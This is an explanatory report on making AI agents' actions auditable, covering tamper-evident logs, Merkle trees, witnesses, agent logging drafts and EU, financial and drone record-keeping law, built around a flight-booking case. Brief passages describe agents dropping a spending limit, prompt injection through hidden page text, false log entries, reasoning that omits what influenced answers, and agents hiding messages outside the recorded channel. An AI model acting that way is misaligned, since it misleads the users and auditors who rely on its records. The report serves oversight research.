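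The sample records in the draft show how an auditor could use this information. Kühlewind and Birkholz present them as separate examples, but they carry the same trace identifier (the label that links the records of one task), so they can be read as a single run. At 10:00, agent-42 creates a calendar event, and the entry lists permission to write to the calendar. At 10:01, it authorises a sub-agent to send email for the next 29 minutes. At 10:02, the user approves a change from reading the calendar to reading and writing. On this reading, the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user allowed it, and it delegated permission to send email although none of the samples grants it that permission. An ordinary log would have shown only that the calendar event was created.

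Outsiders often cannot make such checks with the tokens now in use. According to the IETF working draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), these tokens typically carry permissions that are fixed when the token is issued. The rule that later agents must not exceed the permissions of earlier ones often depends on the issuer's own policy, and another company cannot verify from the token that the issuer enforced it. The agency and the airline may also not have agreed beforehand on whose credentials to accept.

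Attestation connects an action to the software that performed it. In the strongest form that Kühlewind and Birkholz consider, the machine produces evidence about its own state, and a separate verifier checks it against reference values. The result accompanies the record as a checkable claim about what was running, and how it was configured, when the agent acted. This could expose an operator who secretly swaps the model behind a respected identifier. But many agents call a model hosted by another company, and evidence from the agent's machine does not cover that model unless its host provides evidence too. In the weakest form of attestation, the agent only signs a statement about itself.

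### Why the agent should not keep the only record

Kühlewind and Birkholz store the records separately from the agent because the auditor has to examine the agent's own conduct. If a fault caused the agency's agent to overlook the price limit, the same fault could cause it to log that no limit had arrived. They therefore want an independent auditing service to collect the records, sign them with its own key and register the important ones in a public or shared log that only allows additions. They do not fully trust this service either, which is one reason they have the airline's system keep its own records.

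The draft also allows a simpler arrangement, in which each agent runs its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. The auditor then has to trust the operators more, although the company on the other side at least holds a copy.

### The flight booking, entry by entry

Suppose that when the user asked for a cheap flight, the user's agent proposed a limit of $250 and the user agreed. The ticket cost $1,100. Under Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, the records might look like this, with every entry containing the same trace identifier and a reference to an earlier entry.

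| Entry | Source | Type of record | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's app | Interaction | User asks for a cheap flight on Friday and approves a limit of $250 |
| 2 | User's app | Authorisation change | Agent may now buy one ticket for at most $250, where before it could only search |
| 3 | User's agent | Delegation | Agency's agent may buy one ticket for at most $250 |
| 4 | Agency's system | Interaction | Request received: one ticket, at most $250 |
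| 5 | Agency's agent | Delegation | Airline's agent is to supply the next available seat, no price limit |
| 6 | Airline's system | Service | Request received: next available seat, no price limit |
| 7 | Airline's system | Action | Business-class ticket sold for $1,100, non-cancellable |

Entry 5 shows that the request had a spending limit when it reached the agency but not when it left. Entry 6, which comes from outside the agency, confirms this and shows that the airline's agent was not at fault, because it filled the order it received. The record contains every part of the verdict: the action is the hand-over in entry 5, the context is in the other entries, and the finding is a violation of the rule that no agent may drop a spending limit. The signatures protect this evidence, which shows that the agency's agent is responsible.

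A log could score perfectly on responsibility attribution without showing the user what happened to the limit, because all four parties appear in the chain whether the limit was lost at the user's agent, at the agency or not at all. The log must also record the limit at each hand-over, so that an auditor can compare one hand-over with the next.

If entry 3 contained no limit, the user's own agent would be at fault instead, and the user would have to complain to its operator. If nobody had proposed a figure, the log could not settle whether any agent had departed from the request.

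The agency might also refuse to produce entries 4 and 5. The user's agent could still show that it sent a limit, and the airline could show that the request arrived without one. The agency was the only party between them, so the auditor could still attribute the fault to it, as long as a signed receipt or other proof showed that the agency had received the limit.

Putting the $250 limit in the token as well as the message would also help. The airline's system could then refuse a sale above it, and a standard check could detect any agent that widened its authority by removing the limit. If the user's limit exists only in the text that agents pass to one another, it can be lost even when every agent stays within its formal permissions.

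### Standards in progress

An auditor can compare entries 3 to 6 automatically only if three companies write them in a compatible form. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group on this. The request listed existing standards for delegated access, attestation, shared logs and the tracing of web requests, and proposed adapting several of them. It called for only one entirely new element, a data model for the records. The IETF declined the request, and the request's public history does not explain why.

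The November session was exploratory, the kind the IETF holds before deciding whether to form a group. Under its rules, nobody could present a draft solution. The agenda set aside time for three use cases (consumers, companies setting up cloud services, and auditing audio and text) and a proposed charter. The field for limits, which the flight case depended on, is therefore still only a suggestion.

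The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun with a narrower problem. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would focus on agents inside a business, where the business can see and control the systems they use. Its initial phase would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, which rules out most of the flight case. NIST intends to produce a practical guide, with example systems built in its laboratories from commercial technology.

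The paper invited public comments until 2 April, and its questions indicate how much is unsettled. Booth and colleagues asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for one task, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its actions back to a human's authorisation. They also asked how agents could verifiably log both their actions and their intent.

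### Actions and reasons

Intent is much harder to record than action. Entry 5 shows that the agency's agent dropped the price limit, but not why. The agent may have lost the figure while summarising a long message. Its operator may have told it to favour fares that pay the agency a higher commission. Or a web page may have contained hidden text telling agents to ignore budgets.

Some of these explanations leave evidence that a log can record. An auditor who has the operator's instructions and everything the agent read can check for the instruction about commissions and for the hidden text. If neither is there, the explanation probably lies in the model's internal processing, which Nian and colleagues do not expect a log to capture. Kühlewind and Birkholz also state that their architecture does not solve the problem of alignment, which is making the model behind the agent pursue the goals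 people intend.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Kühlewind and Birkholz would let the log include this text where the model exposes it. The written reasoning is further output from the same model, so an auditor cannot rely on it as a statement of motive. A signature can prove which system produced the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text accurately describes what led to the action.

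In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and a hint is easy to use without writing anything down, so the rates may differ for current agents on long tasks. Still, the experiment is a clear warning against treating a reason's absence from the text as evidence that it played no part.

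The fact that the agency's agent dropped the limit may be enough for the user to get a refund, whatever the reason. The reason matters more for preventing a repeat, because the agency would have to change its instructions if they were the cause, while the developer would have to deal with a fault in the model. An experiment would be better evidence of the cause than the agent's own explanation. An auditor could rerun the hand-over many times, with and without the instruction about commissions, and count how often the limit disappears. The log would have to contain the agent's full input and the exact model version, and the developer would have to keep that version available.

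## How a record is made tamper-evident, and what that does not prove

The entries that settled the flight case are useful only if nobody has changed them since. Suppose the auditing service keeps all seven in one log, along with an eighth for the confirmation sent to the user, and someone at the agency gains access to the log. That person edits entry 5, where the agency's agent passed the request to the airline, changing "no price limit" to "at most $250". An auditor reading the log later would suspect the airline of losing the limit.

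A tamper-evident log would expose this edit but not prevent it. Preventing it would require a tamper-proof log, which no software can guarantee. In their late-1990s paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion takes hardware such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

People can trust a record for years without either protection. In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch liable, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Subpostmasters who disputed a figure had little evidence to challenge it, because Fujitsu kept the full transaction data. The Post Office maintained that nobody could alter a branch's transactions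 remotely. In December 2019, the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing convictions.

### A chain of hashes

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. Hashing each entry separately would achieve little, since anyone who edits an entry could replace its hash as well. A hash chain ties the entries together:

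hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on its own entry and, through the previous hash, on every entry before it.

In the eight-entry log, the edit to entry 5 leaves h₁ to h₄ unchanged. The stored h₅ no longer matches the entry, and correcting it changes h₆, h₇ and h₈ in turn. Deleting entry 5, or swapping it with entry 6, would have the same effect. An auditor who kept the original h₈, a single 32-byte value, can recompute the chain from the entries and see that something in the log has changed.

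But the edit succeeds if the editor can also replace the auditor's copy of h₈, since recomputing four hashes takes a fraction of a second. The log's keeper can guard against this by signing the latest hash with a private key. An editor without the key can compute a new h₈ but can't sign it. The editor could still delete every entry after entry 4 and present an old, genuine signature on h₄, so the auditor also needs to know how long the log should be.

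An intruder who finds the signing key on the logging machine can forge signatures. Schneier and Kelsey address this by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine shares a secret starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then replaces the key with its own hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one. The hash can't be reversed in practice, so an intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101 but can't recover the earlier keys or forge replacements for the first 100 entries. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₀ and check the whole log. The logging machine also encrypts the entries with keys derived from the same sequence, so the intruder can't read the earlier ones.

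Once an intruder breaks in, they control what the machine logs. Schneier and Kelsey note that a clever intruder might log a fake attack hours after the real one, which would mislead the victims about how much of the log to trust. Deletions also go undetected until the logging machine next contacts the trusted one. Similarly, if an agent keeps its own log and falls victim to prompt injection, the scheme can protect only the entries it logged before it read the planted text.

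The scheme is suited to a logging machine that can be trusted until someone breaks in. In a commercial dispute, the business that runs the machine may be the party with a motive to edit the log, and it has had the keys from the start.

### A tree of hashes

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore treat the log's keeper as untrusted from the start. The keeper must prove its honesty whenever an auditor asks, so the proofs should be small. With a hash chain, they can be very large. To prove that entry 5 belongs to the log that ends in h₈, the keeper must hand over entries 6, 7 and 8 or their hashes, and in a log of millions of entries this can mean sending most of the log.

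A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proofs much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. Eight entries give fifteen hashes:

| Level | Hashes | Changed by the edit to entry 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries | L1, L2, L3, L4, L5, L6, L7, L8 | L5 |
| Pairs | N12, N34, N56, N78 | N56 |
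| Groups of four | N1234, N5678 | N5678 |
| Root | R | R |

The edit changes four hashes and leaves eleven alone. The keeper signs the root, which covers all eight entries just as h₈ did.

To prove that the original entry 5 is in the log, the keeper supplies the entry and the hashes L6, N78 and N1234. Each is the sibling of a hash on the path from entry 5 up to the root. The auditor hashes the entry to get L5, then hashes L5 with L6 to get N56, N56 with N78 to get N5678, and N5678 with N1234 to get a root. If that root matches the signed one, entry 5 is in the log, in that position and with that wording. To pass off the edited entry under the same root, the keeper would need different data that produced the same hash somewhere along the path, and nobody knows a practical way to find such data.

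The proof contains three hashes because eight is 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a logging system for agents on personal computers, reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 hashes.

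The tree also allows a short proof that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose an auditor kept the signed root of the log when it had six entries. That root was the hash of N1234 joined with N56. The log now has eight entries, and the keeper supplies N1234, N56 and N78. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match the signed values, the first six entries have not changed. If someone had edited entry 5 in between, no value of N56 would produce both roots.

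Crosby and Wallach consider this second proof essential. A signed root exposes changes within one snapshot of the log, but without a link between snapshots, a dishonest keeper could sign a new snapshot that contradicts the last.

They tested the design on four million log messages from thirteen of their department's servers, replayed twenty times to make 80 million. The proof for a randomly chosen message took about 3 kilobytes. With a hash chain it would have taken about 800 megabytes, because the keeper would have had to send 40 million hashes of 20 bytes on average. (The prototype used SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have since found collisions. The agent designs below use SHA-256.)

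On one processor core, the prototype added 1,750 messages a second and spent 83% of its time on signatures. Moving the signing elsewhere would have raised the rate to 10,500. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, almost as much as the 14 gigabytes of messages, but the messages averaged only about 175 bytes. Agents that log their full inputs would write longer messages, so the tree would be a much smaller share of the total. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent messages, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for older messages that it had to fetch from anywhere on the disk.

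An auditor often wants every entry of some kind, such as every payment above $1,000, but a dishonest keeper could leave some out. To prevent this, Crosby and Wallach store an extra value at each node of the tree, in this case the largest payment below it, and include that value in the hashes. The keeper may then skip a branch only if its largest payment is $1,000 or less, which the auditor can check for every skipped branch. The log's designers must choose the searchable values when they create it. The same technique lets a keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others.

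### Witnesses

These proofs protect a log only if someone asks for them. As Crosby and Wallach put it, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing". A keeper who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. Their design needs at least one honest auditor, and it needs the log's users to pass the signed roots they receive on to auditors so that the keeper can't quietly withdraw one. Auditors can share the work, as long as every root has some chance of being checked.

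The largest deployment of these ideas protects websites. A browser recognises a bank's site by a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority issues a criminal a certificate for the bank's address, the criminal can impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs of certificates that anyone can audit, so the bank can search them for certificates it never requested. The intent is for browsers to eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. The IETF's 2021 draft of the same specification explains how outsiders check the logs. Anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and a log that can't provide it is evidently faulty.

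According to Zhang, Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates, so the cryptography works at scale. The auditing may be harder to reproduce for AI agents. Certificates are public, and every bank has a reason to look for those issued in its name, but agents' records are mostly confidential, so many fewer people could inspect them.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), on which *AUDITA* builds, avoids the need for a public log by having machines audit one another. Each machine keeps a hash chain of its messages. When it sends a message, it attaches a signed hash of its log that covers the entry for that message. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own log, so each side has evidence that the other recorded the exchange. A few other machines act as witnesses for each machine. They collect its signed hashes, fetch its log, feed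 the recorded inputs into a reference copy of its software, and compare the results with the outputs in the log.

In PeerReview, a machine exposes another when it has proof that the other broke the protocol, and suspects another while waiting for it to answer a request. Haeberlen and colleagues use both verdicts because a machine that ignores a request looks, for a while, the same as one with a slow connection. PeerReview guarantees completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that if a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct machine, every correct machine will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one faulty machine involved. Accuracy means that no correct machine ever exposes or permanently suspects another correct machine.

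These guarantees require extra processing and network traffic. In tests on a file server, signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request. When each server had two witnesses and the servers audited one another, throughput fell to about a third, although servers could postpone audits to quiet periods. In an email system with five witnesses per machine, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second. Detecting every fault makes traffic grow with the square of the number of machines, which limits the system to hundreds of them. The system can grow much larger if participants accept a small chance of missing a fault.

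PeerReview also requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't do this, especially when a company runs them as a service for many customers at once, so a witness who reran the agency's agent might get a different request even if no one had cheated.

### Designs for agents

*AUDITA* also uses signed messages and replay, but each message must cite the hashes of the messages the sender is acting on and state the effect the sender expects. In the flight case, the agency's request to the airline would cite the user's request with the $250 limit, so the agency could not later deny having acted on it. A recorder seals each batch of messages under a Merkle root. After an accident, the auditor follows the citations back from the harm, then reruns events without a suspect message to see whether the harm still happens.

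The result is a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the harm, and W is the set of other messages the auditor must hold fixed to show this. An agent gets the highest value from any such set that includes one of its messages. If either of two commands alone would have caused an accident, preventing it means changing both, so each sender gets a half. This value measures only involvement. For an agent to be culpable, *AUDITA* also requires that it broke a duty its operators had registered in advance, such as a duty to pass on spending limits.

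In a test with a team of agents solving school mathematics problems, *AUDITA*'s average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model judging from the log. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed no one, while language models named a culprit every time. Forged entries had no effect on its verdicts, but without the signatures and seals, the same forgeries led it to blame an innocent agent in all 450 trials. Insiders with valid keys could still arrange events so that an innocent agent became a real cause of the harm, and did so in all 600 attempts. *AUDITA* never found that agent culpable, because that agent had broken no duty.

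The forgery test is good evidence that signatures matter. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because *AUDITA* and the correct answers it is scored against use the same theory of causation. On an outside benchmark of 184 logs that nobody can rerun, a reduced version of *AUDITA* identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 51% for the best language-model judge. Exact reruns require openly available models that run with fixed settings and handle one request at a time. With a commercial model, *AUDITA* can only estimate how often the harm would have happened anyway.

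Two other designs are individual IETF drafts, not standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format in which each record includes the SHA-256 hash of the previous one. Signatures are optional. Each session should end with a record that contains one hash for the whole session. Operators should also store that hash in a separate system. The draft's expiry date was 29 September 2026.

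To protect privacy, Sharif's format stores hashes of inputs, tool parameters and delegated tasks instead of the text itself. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a copy of the agency's request is genuine, but only if someone kept a copy. The format has a field for the limits placed on a sub-agent, which could record the $250 limit, but that field is also optional.

IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), the other individual draft, gives each agent its own log at a registry, which signs a Merkle root every five minutes. Independent witnesses check that each root extends the last one they saw, add their own signatures, and publish them where the registry can't write. An agent can also log a hash of its memory at the end of a session and compare it at the start of the next, to detect whether anyone has altered the memory in between. Readers must learn which of four results a check produced:

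- "Witnessed" means that every proof holds and that a witness known to the reader has confirmed the log's continuity.
- "Consistent-unwitnessed" means that the proofs hold against a registry key that the reader got independently, but no such witness has confirmed them.
- "Unanchored" means that the proofs hold, but every key used to check them came with the record itself.
- "Diverged" means that a proof failed or that a witness's evidence contradicts the record.

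The third result exists because of a mistake in the project's software. Reviewers found that the software sometimes checked signatures with a key supplied in the same file, so a forger could have invented a history, signed it with a new key and enclosed that key. The project's developers then found another fault that let a forger fake proofs for logs of more than about four billion entries. Evidently, sound mathematics does not protect a log from errors in the program that checks it. A registry already uses the design for more than 600 agents, but no outside party has yet built a checker from the draft alone.

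### Four ways a log can mislead

Even with correct software, a dishonest operator's most drastic option is to rewrite the whole log. If the agency runs its own log and holds the keys, it can edit entry 5, recompute every hash and sign the new root, and every check inside the log will pass. Zhang acknowledges that the system in *Right to History* can't stop this, because a person with full control of the computer can rebuild the entire tree. Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys don't help either if the agency also controls the machine that holds A₀.

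The remedy is a root that left the agency's control before the edit. Crosby and Wallach mention publishing roots in a newspaper. Sharif's separately stored session hash and the witnesses in *The Agent Record* serve the same purpose. A witness is useful only if it has seen an earlier root. That draft therefore gives no weight to a witness's first signature on a log, since a registry could rename a rewritten log and present it as new. Edits made before the first root is sent out remain undetectable, so a five-minute schedule leaves a gap of about five minutes. A stolen key creates a longer gap, because nobody can distinguish the thief's signatures from the agent's until the owner revokes the key.

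The agency could also keep two logs. It might show the user's auditor a version in which its agent forwarded the limit, and the airline's auditor a version in which the user never set one. Each version would have valid hashes and signatures, so neither auditor could detect the deception alone. If the auditors compare roots and find two different ones for logs of the same length, both signed by the agency, they have proof that it produced two versions. If the logs differ in length, the auditors can ask for proof that the longer one extends the shorter, which the agency can't produce. PeerReview's witnesses look for the same contradiction when they gather a machine's signed hashes from everyone it has dealt with. Companies could compare roots without showing each other their records, because a root doesn't reveal the entries beneath it.

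An entry that was never written is harder to detect. If the agency's agent sends its request to the airline and logs nothing, the hashes of the remaining entries are still correct. Evidence of the gap has to come from someone else. In PeerReview, this evidence is the other machine's signed acknowledgement. *The Agent Record* proposes that the registry sign a receipt for each entry it accepts, which the agent can show if the entry never appears. The airline could also adopt the browsers' rule for certificates and refuse any order without proof that the agency has logged it.

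Receipts exist only where an action reaches another party through a recorded channel. *AUDITA* found that when 31% of the agents' coordination moved off that channel, 0.157 of the responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, became invisible, although the audit still blamed nobody wrongly. A checkpoint that records each tool call before it runs, like the one in Aegis, would catch some of these actions, but not a message that an agent hides in a file that other agents read.

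The log alone cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was made. If the agency's agent drops the limit but records that it passed the limit on, the entry can still have a valid signature, a place in the tree and the confirmation of ten witnesses. These prove only that the agent made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log would show no tampering, and detecting the error would take another station nearby or a satellite image. In the flight case, the airline's own record of the request provides the comparison. If it shows no limit, one of the two companies has a false record, and the agency cannot change its account because it signed the entry. When only one party observed something, such as what an agent considered before acting, there may be no second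 record to compare.

Fujitsu's staff could alter Horizon's records, and some records were wrong from the start. Suppose each branch had signed its transactions with a key that never left the building, and had sent a root to an outside witness every day. Fujitsu's staff could not then have inserted a transaction in a subpostmaster's name, or changed an old one, without causing a mismatch. But when a bug produced a false shortfall, the branch's own terminal would have signed it. The subpostmaster would have faced the same wrong figure, with cryptographic proof that nobody had changed it since. To challenge it, they would have needed records from outside Horizon, such as customers' receipts, bank statements or a count of the cash in the safe.

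## What existing law requires

EU and US AI laws would not have required any company in the flight case to keep the entries that settled it. The law does require some automated systems to carry an identifier or keep a log, and such rules applied to trading software, drones and cars before they applied to AI agents. These laws can be compared on five points: what must be identified, what must be recorded, who keeps the record, how long it must last, and whether later changes to it must be detectable.

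### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and the management of critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. Neither list includes booking flights or drafting emails for an employee. For agents that do such things, the Act generally requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, not which system it is or whose.

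Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, that help monitor the system after its sale, and that let deployers monitor its operation. The provider must work out which events those are, and the level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose.

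The article requires specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and which people verified the result. The article does not require the log to identify which copy of the software found the match.

Other systems could comply with Article 12 and still not record what an investigator needs. Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant because another agent told it to exclude anyone without a degree. A log of scores and errors might be enough to monitor the hiring agent's performance, but it wouldn't show who introduced the requirement or whether they had the authority to. In Nian and colleagues' terms, a rule about authority would be undecidable from that log.

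Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If an employer rents a hiring agent, the employer may hold the log of the agent's tool calls while the provider holds the log of the model's inputs and outputs. The articles don't require a shared identifier for matching the two. A provider or deployer could also lawfully delete a log long before an injured person sues, since EU product liability law generally allows three years to bring a claim.

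Authorities can demand a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. If the same corporate group develops both an AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise the system. A person harmed by an AI system has no such right to the logs, although people affected by some high-risk decisions can ask the deployer for an explanation.

None of these three articles mentions protecting logs against alteration. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance, but it does not cover an operator who edits its own log. A company that gives an authority misleading information can face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. This deters a company from falsifying a log only if someone is likely to notice, and the Act does not require a hash chain, signature or outside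 copy, which would make changes easier to detect.

### What the EU register identifies

Providers of most Annex III systems must also register themselves and the system in an EU database before they sell it. An entry includes the provider's name, the system's trade name and any further reference needed to identify and trace it. Public authorities that use such systems must register their use too. The European Parliament had already called for a register of advanced robots in its 2017 resolution on robotics.

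This register has one entry per product. If two hundred companies run the same hiring agent, the provider registers it once, and nobody registers the individual sessions or the sub-agents they create. The register identifies the developer, which is useful when the fault lies in the model. It doesn't supply the thin identity that Arbel and colleagues describe, which would link a particular action to whoever was responsible for it.

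Under *Article 49, EU AI Act*, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the register's restricted sections, which list systems for policing, migration and border control. Providers of critical-infrastructure systems register them at national level instead.

If a provider concludes that a system poses no significant risk, the system falls outside the high-risk class even though its use is listed in Annex III, and the logging rules for that class do not apply. The provider must still document the assessment and register the system, although a 2026 amendment shortens the registration entry.

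### The 2026 postponement

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. *Article 12* will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The retention duties in Articles 19 and 26 follow the same timetable. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

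The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The preamble doesn't list registration among the postponed duties, but the regulation does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. Until those rules apply, a provider would probably have nothing to register as high-risk.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, an Annex III system sold before December 2027 comes under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

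This exemption depends on what counts as the same system. Under the preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same "type and model" without extra obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A provider that first sold a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to new customers in 2029 with no logging capability. The rule is fairly easy to apply to lifts, but agents change every few weeks, and their providers will have a reason to describe each change as too small to affect the design.

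The amendment takes robots and other machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and instructs the Commission to add equivalent requirements, including one on keeping logs, to the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028. That regulation, which applies from January 2027, already comes closer to requiring tamper evidence than the AI Act does, because it requires machinery to collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in the software it needs to operate safely. This requirement does not cover changes to the log of what the machine did.

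### The draft logging standards

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Two standards on logging are in preparation.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), groups the events to log under the purposes in Article 12: hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and monitoring by deployers. It also sets requirements for reassessing over time which events to log. The draft would help a provider who did not know how to start choosing events.

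The draft has a heading for log protection, which the Act itself lacks. But it fits log protection, privacy, coverage of the system's life cycle and the rules on storage onto a single page, so it can hardly go into detail about hash trees and witnesses. None of its headings concerns the identity of a running agent or the chain of delegation behind an action. The draft is also written mainly for the organisations that put AI systems on the market, but in a dispute between agents, the businesses that run them would hold much of the evidence.

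The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. The information model may be its most useful part, because an auditor can compare two companies' logs more easily if both describe events the same way. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents it depends on.

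Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither standard was final: the international one had reached its final draft, on which national standards bodies vote, and the European one had reached the enquiry stage, when they comment. CEN-CENELEC warns on the cover of its draft that the text may change without notice, so the section on log protection could still become stricter or weaker.

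### Codes for trading algorithms

Since January 2018, financial regulators have been identifying software that acts on its own. A regulation called MiFIR requires investment firms in the EU to report trades in shares, bonds or similar instruments to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. Delegated Regulation 2017/590 sets out the contents of the report, including two fields that can hold a code for an algorithm.

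The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the UK regulator's copy of one of these rules, uses field 57 to identify the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell. Field 59, in the companion rule that Better Regulation reproduces, identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the trade, for example by choosing the trading venue. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which governs how firms run their trading software, distinguishes the same two kinds of algorithm. One transaction can therefore carry two codes, which helps a regulator tell whether a problem arose in the decision or in its execution. The equivalent in the flight case would be to record separately which agent decided on business class and which one placed the order.

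The identifying code must be unique to a set of software code or a trading strategy, the firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version, and it must be unique over time, so the firm can't give an old code to a new algorithm. This is a persistent identity because it combines a name with at least part of a rule for what counts as the same thing. The rule doesn't define how large a change makes a new algorithm. But firms must also record each material change to their trading software, including when it was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was, so a regulator can check what a code referred to on a given day.

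The codes have limits that would matter for AI agents. Each firm chooses its own, so a code means little until the firm explains it. The firm fills in field 57 only when it trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money. If a client's own software picked the trade, the report does not identify that software. When several people in the firm made the decision, the firm names only the person with primary responsibility and leaves out the others.

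EU rules require firms to keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. Firms must also make it easy for anyone to find out what a record contained before a correction, and prevent any other manipulation or alteration. Similar American rules let securities brokers choose between storage that nobody can rewrite or erase and a system with an audit trail that makes it possible to recreate the original record. Neither set of rules prescribes cryptography, but both show that legislators can require a result and leave the method to the firm.

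The daily report adds a further safeguard by giving the regulator its own copy of the main facts by the next evening. If a firm later edited those facts in its records, they would contradict a copy the firm can't change. Like a witness in a hash-based log, the regulator's copy can reveal later edits, but only to the fields in the report.

The benefit of the algorithm codes is harder to establish. Regulators routinely use transaction reports to look for market abuse, but published cases seldom show whether a code in field 57 or 59 made a difference. The reports' accuracy also depends on the firms' systems. In 2019, the FCA fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for failures that affected about 220 million transaction reports over almost ten years. Those reports all predate the codes, but similar failures could lead firms to misreport their algorithms.

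### Drones that announce themselves

Most drones in the United States must broadcast their identity while they fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued this requirement, called the Remote ID rule, in 2021 and has enforced it fully since March 2024. A drone with Remote ID built in sends a radio message about once a second containing an identifier, the time, and the positions of the drone and its control station. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver, including many phones, can read it.

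The identifier is normally the drone's serial number, which the FAA can connect to a registered owner. The rule also allows a session ID, a single-flight code that the FAA can trace to the owner but bystanders can't. This resembles Flanagan's suggestion that a service could check an agent's authority without learning who granted it, as long as an auditor could find out later.

Remote ID identifies drones but keeps hardly any record of their flights. Nobody has to store the broadcasts, so a flight leaves no Remote ID record unless someone was listening. The FAA originally proposed that drones also report over the internet to service companies, which would have kept the data for six months, but it dropped this from the final rule. Manufacturers must make the function hard to tamper with, but the rule does not require messages to be digitally signed, and hobbyists have shown that cheap equipment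 can broadcast messages for drones that don't exist.

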